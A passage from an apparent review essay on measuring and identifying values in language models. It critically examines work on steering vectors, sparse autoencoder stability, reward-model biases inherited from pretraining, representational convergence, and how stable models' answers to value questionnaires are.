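A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, but the limit is too loose to be useful. The squared logit distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The 2025 paper had proposed another distance, based on the variance of differences in log-probability, which has a similar drawback. For a model with 3,584 dimensions, the guarantee for this distance is informative only when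 the distance is below about 0.00014.

The choice of distance matters when developers distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it). Nielsen and colleagues tested this with a network that recognised both the class of a bird and attributes such as the colour of its crest. Smaller models trained to match its probabilities under KL divergence classified birds about as well as the original, but linear probes on their activations identified the attributes barely better than chance. Those trained to match its logits classified birds slightly less well but preserved the attributes much better. In one version, the probes' accuracy was 17 percentage points below the original's.

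These are small image networks, and a distilled language model may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, a company could compress an assistant, confirm that the compressed model gives nearly the same answers, and still find that no linear probe for fairness works on it.

### Reward models

Language models' outputs at least determine their own probabilities. Reward models raise a different problem, because their scores are supposed to measure something outside the network, namely what people prefer. A reward model is a network that scores an assistant's answers, and developers often use one in post-training. They typically train it on human comparisons between two answers with the Bradley–Terry formula:

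P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Since raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can shift by a different amount without changing the predicted choices. If a reward model gives 7 to advice about a thieving brother and 2 to a summary of a contract, this doesn't show that people value the advice more. The utilities that Gilg and colleagues estimated from Gemma's choices also have an arbitrary zero point, but they must all shift by the same amount because the tasks came from one pool.

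The comparisons determine the scale of the scores only under an assumption about how noisy the raters are. Doubling the scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted probability of preferring A from 0.73 to 0.88. But if the raters are noisier, so that the formula should divide the difference by 2, the doubled scores give 0.73 again. A probability of 0.73 also has more than one explanation. Every rater might lean slightly towards A, or 73% of them might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish these, although the two cases call for different assistants.

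There is more ambiguity when a system acts over several steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward function can't be detected from various kinds of data. Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing a task. We could instead give it 4 points for reaching the halfway stage, take them away if it goes back, and give it 6 for finishing from there. Every complete route still earns 10, so the best way to act is the same. Behaviour alone won't show whether the halfway stage is valuable in itself or only as a step towards finishing.

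Another change moves reward between the possible results of one action. If an action has two equally likely results, rewards of 10 and 0 lead to the same choices as rewards of 5 and 5, provided the system maximises average reward. If the probability of the first result then rises to 90%, the averages become 9 and 5, so only the first reward function favours the action over a guaranteed reward of 6. Asking people to compare the two results directly would have resolved this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that the remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of data, and that its importance depends on how we use the reward function.

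### Preferences or mistakes

All of these methods assume some link between what people want and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer this link from behaviour alone. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

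Suppose Dana always keeps quiet when a relative does something wrong. She might value loyalty and act on it competently. She might want to expose her relatives but always do the opposite of what would achieve her aims. Or she might have no preference and keep quiet out of habit. Each account fits everything she does and, with suitable details added, would also fit whatever she did in any other situation. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such degenerate accounts are always among the simplest.

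The difference between the accounts affects how an assistant should help Dana, even though they make the same predictions. The assistant should respect her silence if she values loyalty, but help her speak up if she is failing to do what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we need normative assumptions about what counts as evidence of a preference, which we can't get from observing behaviour. We might assume, for example, that people usually regret outcomes they didn't want and usually describe their regrets honestly. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and the proof gives no reason to think they are false. We could also study how someone plans when we already know the goal. If Dana plays chess to win, we can learn from her blunders what kinds of mistake she makes and allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. But this also assumes that she plans in much the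 same way at a chessboard as in a family crisis.

Researchers can examine a language model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, which is an advantage. If a network ranked replies by how well they served a goal and then reversed the ranking, researchers might find the reversal and remove it. But they would still have to decide whether the network's preference was the ranking before the reversal or the one after it, because the activations aren't labelled.

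## Whether repeated extractions and separate models agree

When the evidence fits several representations of a value, researchers can repeat the work to see how much their choice among them depends on their method or on chance. They can extract a steering vector by a second method, train a sparse autoencoder from a second random seed, or look for the same value in a model that another company trained.

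### Steering vectors within one model

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't reveal which direction represents a trait, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Their proof concerns the Jacobian J(x), a table of how much each of the model's logits changes when each entry of the activation h rises slightly. For weak steering along v after a prompt x,

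logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJ(x)v

The null space of J(x) contains every vector v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v changes nothing in this approximation:

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v + J(x)v₀ = J(x)v

Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it needs a null space that contains more than the zero vector. The Jacobian has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation. Llama-3.1-8B has far more tokens than its 4,096 activation entries, so the Jacobian's shape doesn't force any direction to be inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the effective rank is often low, so most directions have much weaker effects than the strongest few. But a large enough multiple of v₀ would make even a weak effect visible. Llama and Qwen models do have one almost exactly inert direction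 for each prompt, because a normalisation step before the output discards the length of the final activation, but that direction changes with the prompt.

The paper defines two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for every prompt, but its proof treats the null space as if all prompts shared it. Suppose a model has one output and two-entry activations, and its Jacobian is (1, 0) for a prompt about a family and (0, 1) for a prompt about a contract. Adding (0, 5) to a steering vector then has no effect on the output for the first prompt but a large effect for the second. Each prompt has a direction that leaves its output unchanged, but the two directions differ, so any nonzero addition changes the output for at least one prompt.

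Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by recording activations for 200 prompts and counting the directions along which they varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 such directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, and treated the rest as inert. But changing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still change the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check this against the Jacobian. The number of prompts also limits the count, because 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions. If there was one activation per prompt, at least 3,897 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have looked inert regardless of how the model used them.

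### What the steering experiments show

The main experiment covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a mean-difference vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the model with v, then with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs for 100 new prompts. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

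These random vectors did not come from the null space, and the perturbed vector still contained all of v. We would therefore expect a similar result even if v were the only direction that affected formality, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions has almost no effect on formality. Researchers rely on this when they use random vectors as a control for steering.

The comparison also needs a baseline. A difference of 0.12 is minor if v raises formality by two standard deviations, but it is more than half of the effect if v raises formality by only 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the trait scores at each steering strength, but their tables of trait scores compare steered outputs only with each other.

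A small average difference also doesn't establish equivalence. If we treat the two sets of 100 outputs as independent, the 95% margin of error on d is about 0.28, so the observed 0.12 is compatible with values from −0.16 to 0.40. If there were no true difference, chance alone would produce absolute values of d averaging about 0.11. The results therefore give no sign that the vectors differ, but they can't exclude a modest difference. An equivalence test would require the whole interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. That test would compare only averages, so a vector that made half the answers more formal and the other half less formal could pass it.

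Some results were also above the threshold. When the researchers tried 50 random directions one at a time, the average was 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen, and 0.27 for sentiment and 0.24 for politeness in Llama. In a test on several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers for these traits. But calculating d involves dividing by the spread of the scores, so noise should make a real difference look smaller.

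The logits are more informative than the trait scores because the proof is about logits. The table gives the distance between the model's logits with and without steering, and how much further they moved when the researchers added the random vector, which here had the same length as v.

| Trait | Llama: steering with v | Llama: adding the random vector | Qwen: steering with v | Qwen: adding the random vector |
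|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

These vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering itself did, whereas an inert vector would have moved them by about zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead stress that adding the random vector to v changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. Geometry explains most of this difference. Replacing v with a vector of the same length at right angles to it moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that vector does, so the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if every direction affected the logits equally. In Qwen, the ratio is between 0.67 and 0.73.

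In another experiment, the researchers compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27. The cosine was lowest for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. The researchers describe these two vectors as nearly opposite, although the angle between them is about 123 degrees.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the activations vary as much along −u as along u, and the paper's description of the experiment gives no rule for choosing it. With the sign flipped, the cosine would be an unremarkable 0.54. The flip could explain the similar effects only if the researchers steered with the flipped vector. If they steered with the vector as listed, the result suggests that neither vector had much effect. Suppose the two vectors have equal length and only the component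 along v affects sentiment. If v raises the score by E, the other vector lowers it by 0.54E, so their effects differ by 1.54E. A difference of 0.19 then gives an E of about 0.12, which is negligible by the paper's threshold.

The conclusion still holds in a simpler form that doesn't require the Jacobian to have a null space. A trait score is a single number. If it depends on the activation h only through a weighted sum w · h, then adding any vector v with the same w · v changes the score equally, and these vectors form a 4,095-dimensional set in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space. So when a vector makes a model more formal, this shows that some component of the vector affects formality, not that the whole vector represents it.

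Researchers who can read activations also have more evidence than the model's outputs. The mean difference in activations between formal and informal texts is a specific vector, and adding a random vector to it yields a vector that is no longer that difference. Steering does not establish whether the model itself uses the mean difference. The same reasoning applies to a loyalty vector, but the effect sizes may not carry over, because all five traits concern style or character and none is a Schwartz value or a moral foundation.

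### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would settle such questions by finding the features a model really uses. If they do find those features, training one again should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights.

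The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to match features between the two dictionaries. They used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a unique partner in the other dictionary so that the average cosine between partners is as high as possible. They did this once for the directions the encoder reads and once for those the decoder writes. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees).

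By this standard, autoencoders with about 33,000 features had 42% of their features in common when trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model. In Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features had only 30% in common. The lower figure may be due to the number of features rather than the larger model, because autoencoders with more features also overlapped less within Pythia. The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained from different seeds. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

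Shared features tended to be easier to interpret, but some features with no counterpart also had clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to stray characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder could have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

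The amount of overlap depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active for each token. The older type, which penalises the total of the weights, gave more similar dictionaries. Earlier studies using smaller dictionaries of that type had found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap.

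### What unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

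The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The comparable figures from Paulo and Belrose are 42% and 30%. Gerasimov and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they required only the decoder directions to match. They also used a smaller dictionary and a different part of a different model.

Stable features contributed more to the reconstructions and to the model's predictions than unstable ones did. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did less damage to both the reconstructions and the predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of a text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

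Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other autoencoders, but the space they jointly covered did. The main directions among one autoencoder's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's activations for texts about dividing things fairly vary only within a plane. A feature's weight can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs at least three features to reach every point in the plane. One run learns features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every text perfectly. But every feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so the matching rule finds nothing in common. If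 the activation for a story about sharing a cake equally lies at 0 degrees, it activates one feature in the first dictionary. In the second, it activates two at once:

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87)

Someone using the first dictionary might name a single "equal shares" feature, while someone using the second would have no reason to.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 20 lay in one plane and 80 did not. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that features sharing a small space can produce the instability, though they note that this may not be the cause of every unstable feature in a real model.

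### Naming a fairness feature

Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on a language model and finds a feature that is active on texts about wages, juries and shared cakes. The name "fairness" may describe those texts well, but the researcher doesn't yet know whether the feature reflects the model or only that training run. A convincing explanation is not enough to tell. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, some of the features still received high scores for their explanations. Very few of them reappeared across seeds, so checking stability revealed a problem that was not visible in the explanation scores.

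Neither study looked for features that represent values, and their findings make it hard to predict whether a fairness feature would be stable. Stable features more often describe broad meanings than particular strings of letters, which makes a stable fairness feature more likely. But stable features also appear more often in text, and explicit talk of fairness is rare compared with, say, mentions of percentages.

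The reproducible subspace is too large to identify fairness specifically. It covers all the unstable features together, and its effective dimension is about 60% of the full activation space, so it would include a great deal besides fairness. To identify a fairness subspace, a researcher would have to collect the features active on fairness texts in each run and check whether those features span the same small space every time.

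A stable feature can also miss cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates instead of a general one in some cases where the general one should also apply. For example, a feature for words that start with "S" may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. A fairness feature could likewise miss "fair trade" in every run. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as linear probes may be more reliable for researchers who already know which concept they want.

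Repetition can also improve the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the features that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and many more of its features were stable. This is a sensible way to look for value features, although it requires several training runs instead of one.

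### Why separate learners might converge

Two separately trained networks could differ much more than repeated extractions from one model, but there are general arguments that they should end up with similar concepts. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. A tree contains an enormous number of atoms, but almost none of that detail matters to anything far away. The information that does matter, such as the tree's height, species and location, fits into a short summary. If the world in general works this way, any learner that has to predict it with limited resources should arrive at much the same summaries.

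The hypothesis allows a learner's interests to affect which concepts it uses. A learner that never had to predict anything about plants might have no concept of a tree. But on this view, the learner's concepts still come from a fixed set, which doesn't include a long series of slight variants of "tree".

Critics doubt that the set of available concepts is fixed. When a program reduces a photograph to 100 colours, the best palette changes slightly depending on the photograph and how we measure error, and concepts might vary in the same gradual way. A defender can accept small variations and still expect the choices between concepts to be discrete. If data points form six clumps, different algorithms may draw the edges slightly differently, or merge the clumps into two or three groups, but they won't produce every arrangement in between.

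Another objection is that concepts depend on tasks. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress against a reference island that may not exist. Western anthropologists sailed the same ocean but thought in terms of maps, and they found this method very hard to understand.

This objection is more serious for values than for trees. The hypothesis most directly supports shared concepts of the things people value, such as other people, their health and their homes. It supports a shared concept of fairness less directly, because fairness is not a physical object with a short summary and may depend on what creatures need from one another when they cooperate. A learner without such needs would have little reason to form the concept, except to predict text by people who have it. Like Franklin-Hall's account of kinds, the argument therefore works best for learners with similar aims.

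### Do models converge in practice?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

Much of the evidence on whether separate models agree comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they find the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. The score is the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share. Huh and colleagues found that this score rose as language models improved.

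Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the size of the models can distort such comparisons. Some measures give wide networks a high score even if their activations are unrelated, because a small sample in many dimensions produces chance correlations. Deep networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair will look better by luck alone. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times and find the score τ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

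(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. A raw score of 0.30 may look substantial, but if τ is 0.25 the calibrated score is only about 0.07.

The correction lowered the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's quality from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them, and name this weaker claim after Aristotle.

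In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models would pick it. Among millions, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the proportion of shared neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement was stable only if the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection. The models agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Agreement improved with better language models, but this trend levelled off among recent ones.

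The two papers are more compatible than they may seem, because Gröger and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the neighbourhoods that survived the correction are themselves broad categories. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, where models implement similar computations, and strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. Recurring patterns across many models support weak universality, but the evidence for strong universality is more fragile.

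Neither study tested values. The captions mostly describe what a photograph can show, and a caption about a courthouse contains little information about justice. Agreement on categories such as cars and birds would be a poor basis for claims about how models draw fine moral distinctions, such as the one between loyalty and authority.

Comparing two language models is more relevant to values, and the criticism is weaker there. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing as the collection grew. Loyalty and authority also nearly merged in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, which is some evidence of agreement about values in particular. But those models came from developers who train on much of the same public text, and the researchers tested them all with the same scenarios. Models could agree because fairness is a natural category, because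 they learned one written culture's idea of it, or because the scenarios shared a bias.

Comparing vision models with language models partly controls for shared text, but vision models offer little to compare on fairness. It would be more informative to train language models on writing from communities that had little contact with one another, then compare the models' value directions on translated scenarios. If the arrangement of values differed as much as the communities did, shared text would better explain why today's models agree.

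The transformations that the linear identifiability theorem allows can also change which items are nearest to each other without changing any output. Low agreement on nearest neighbours therefore doesn't show that two models would treat a moral question differently.

### Reward models with the same training data

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement in scores instead of activations. Developers usually train a reward model from an existing language model. If the human comparisons fully determined what the reward model favours, the choice of starting model would not matter.

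The researchers first examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every possible one-token answer. They compared how the models ranked words from two published lists. One divides words into agency (individual achievement and freedom) and communion (relationships with others), and the other covers the five moral foundations. They ranked words within each prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of reward scores didn't affect the comparison.

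The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, five of the top ten answers for a Gemma-based model were communion words such as "Love", and none were agency words. For a Llama-based model, about 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words such as "Freedom". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect what the models favour.

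The results for the moral foundations are harder to interpret. When asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher for both questions, which suggests that they favour those words as answers rather than that they value loyalty more.

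These reward models came from different developers with different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between agency and communion was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

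The difference was already present before any reward training, in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to the same words. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored further towards Llama than "Love" on a measure based on these probabilities.

This consistency makes it unlikely that the difference comes from one random seed. But the researchers used a fixed seed for each of their own training runs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much two reward models from the same base would disagree. It also doesn't identify which feature of the base models is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in data, size and design.

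Preference data mostly compares longer replies and contains few one-word answers. It therefore leaves the scores for single words largely undetermined, so those scores depend heavily on the starting model. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, so the problem is probably not limited to single words. Two reward models could agree closely on a developer's test set and still lead assistants to respond differently to questions that the set doesn't cover.

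These scores are closer to expressed values than to value concepts, because an assistant trained with a reward model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Llama and Gemma could represent freedom and love in almost the same way and still rank them differently.

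## Whether models' answers show stable values

Reward scores affect which values an assistant comes to express, but its answers are more direct evidence of what it favours. Researchers can collect answers without access to a model's activations, so they have tested far more models this way. The main difficulty is that changing only the form of a question may change the model's answer.

### From answers to scores

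Most researchers give models questionnaires written for people. In Schwartz's questionnaires, each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it important to look after those close to them. Respondents rate how similar they are to that person, usually from 1 to 6. The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, has more direct questions, such as how important family is in the respondent's life.

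*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of scoring a model's answer to such questions. The first compares how likely each option label, such as "A" or "B", is to be the next token. The second scores the whole answer, such as "A. Very important", by the average probability of its tokens. The third samples several replies and counts how often the model picks each option. Counting can miss unlikely answers. With five samples at a common setting that favours likely tokens, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing.

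On a rating scale, a model can rate every value as important. To prevent this, some researchers make the model choose between two actions that serve different values, or sort a long list of statements into a fixed number of places. Others label the values that appear in real conversations instead of testing the model.

### One question in two orders

Suppose a model is asked how important family is and given four possible answers. Without any bias, it would choose them with probabilities in the ratio 4:5:2:1, but it also gives double weight to whichever option is labelled A.

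| Option | Points | Weight without bias | Weight if A is "very important" | Weight if A is "not at all important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rather important | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Not very important | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not at all important | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average score | | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.85 |

Reversing the options lowers the average score by 0.4 points and changes the most likely answer from "very important" to "rather important", although the question means the same thing. Wording can also change the score. If a different instruction made the model triple the weight of A instead of doubling it, the score in the original order would rise from 3.25 to 3.40.

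Averaging the two orders doesn't fully solve the problem. "Very important" still gets a larger share than "rather important", 40% against 35%, because label A always goes to one of the two extreme options. If the researcher rotates the options so that each one has label A once, "rather important" gets 41%, close to its unbiased 42%.

### How much real answers change

Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three prompt styles, reversed the order of the options and replaced their labels. Answers changed considerably under all three scoring methods. Scores based on the whole answer changed least, and larger models were more stable. Models sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the order and labels of the options.

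Some of the instability came from how the answers were scored. A tokenizer treats "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some models put most of their probability on the version with the space. Counting the wrong version could change more than half of a model's answers.

The scores also only weakly predicted how models judged particular actions. In one scenario, a spouse suggests that the couple's elderly parents move in. The model rated two responses, preparing a room and finding assisted living nearby. In most cases, the correlation between a model's survey answers and such ratings was only 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations may understate the connection, since someone who values family highly could reasonably choose either response.

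*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave consistent answers when asked the same questions repeatedly. Each model answered a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and 1,613 two-option scenarios ten times. The researchers also asked for free-text answers ten times and checked whether their stance stayed the same.

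| Model | Questionnaire items where the answer changed at least once | Scenarios where the chosen action changed at least once | Questionnaire items with a consistent stance in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% |

On the questionnaire, GLM4 looks like the least stable model when it has to pick a number and the most stable when it writes freely, while Mistral shows the reverse. A single ranking of models by stability would therefore depend on the answer format.

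The first measure is also strict. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will still change at least once in ten attempts on about 65% of items. It also counts a move from 5 to 6 the same as a move from 1 to 6. But never changing an answer does not prove that a value is stable, because a model that always picked option 3 would pass. After minor changes to the prompt, Mistral gave its original questionnaire answer only about 21% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from random picks among six options.

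Llama-3-8B tended to choose the second option in the two-option scenarios. When Du and colleagues swapped the content of the options, it chose the same action in only 36% of cases. Random choices would give 50%, so the model often followed position rather than content. Changing only the labels had much less effect.

In another test, a second copy of the same model argued for whichever action the first had rejected. Llama-3-8B changed its choice after one round in 91.9% of scenarios. A model that nearly always switches in this test has no firm preference for either action, even though changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable. Models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with how consistently they answered.

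### Human-like correlations between values

A model's individual answers might be unstable but still consistent with one another. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire covering Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Each model completed it 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperature settings. They then calculated how the values correlated across the 300 runs, placed them on a plane so that correlated values lay close together, and compared the result with data from 53,472 people.

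With only the standard instructions, the models fitted the human pattern badly. The sum of squared differences between the positions was 0.42 to 0.92, where zero would be a perfect match. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 with the Value Anchor prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws. Instructions to answer as people with particular names, jobs or hobbies usually gave sums in between.

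The poor result with the standard prompt is weak evidence of incoherence. Each model gave nearly the same answers in every run, so there was little variation from which to compute correlations. One person who completed the questionnaire 300 times might not reproduce the human circle either, because the circle describes differences between people.

The good result has a fairly simple explanation. When the prompt emphasised one value, models scored that value highest, its neighbours on the circle next, and distant values lowest. In all but one model, the scores followed roughly a cosine curve. Suppose a value at angle t gets a score of

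cos(t − a)

when the prompt emphasises the value at angle a. If the emphasised values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values at angles t₁ and t₂ is exactly

cos(t₁ − t₂)

Neighbours then correlate strongly, and opposites have a correlation of −1. The circle in the results therefore follows from how the model infers the rest of a person's values from the one given in the prompt. This ability is interesting, but it is evidence about how the model represents other people's values, since the model could infer values equally well for a rule-follower and a rebel without favouring either.

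### A narrow range across 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, tried to measure models' own values on a much larger scale. They gave 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models in each of 625 contexts, which combined four factors (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. The paper reports about 31.8 million queries. One answer per question, context and model would take only about 16 million, so each model may have answered everything twice, perhaps with and without written reasoning.

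The researchers converted the models' answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with those of about 95,000 people. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from a difference in average scores, not in how much the scores varied. Leading models were mostly closest to a group that made up only 10.5% of survey respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

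This is good evidence that models are poor substitutes for a survey of the public. Zhang and colleagues go further and describe a "crystallized" core of values that becomes tighter in more advanced models, but their results don't clearly support this. The ten open models in their main table vary less on average than the larger closed ones, and two recent Claude models vary most. Zhang and colleagues also compare the variation in one model's answers with the variation among all the people in a country, but one person answering in different moods would probably also vary less than a country.

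Prompts about social norms significantly changed scores on eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. A statistical model that included the context and whether the language model reasoned in writing explained about 60% of the variation in scores on average. Much of the apparent instability when researchers pool all the contexts is therefore predictable. Written reasoning made models less sensitive to most contexts but about 13% more sensitive to risk.

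The paper's separate evidence that models are both erratic and stubborn is less relevant because it comes from predicting which emoji belongs to a tweet. Repeatedly choosing a different emoji from the one the poster used doesn't show that a model has a value that resists correction.

### Telling values apart and ranking them

A model's answers are harder to interpret if it confuses one value with another. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to name the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. After one model was excluded for often giving unusable answers, the rest agreed with the reference label 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three choices 89.2% of the time. About 51% of the errors were confusions with an adjacent value on Schwartz's circle of values, compared with the 24% expected from the models' general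 tendency to choose certain labels.

Models confused many pairs of values mostly in one direction. They labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases but made the opposite error in only 2.9%. They often treated a demand for everyone's welfare as kindness between individuals. Some of the disagreement comes from the texts, since two human annotators chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. The models also received only the names of the values, without definitions.

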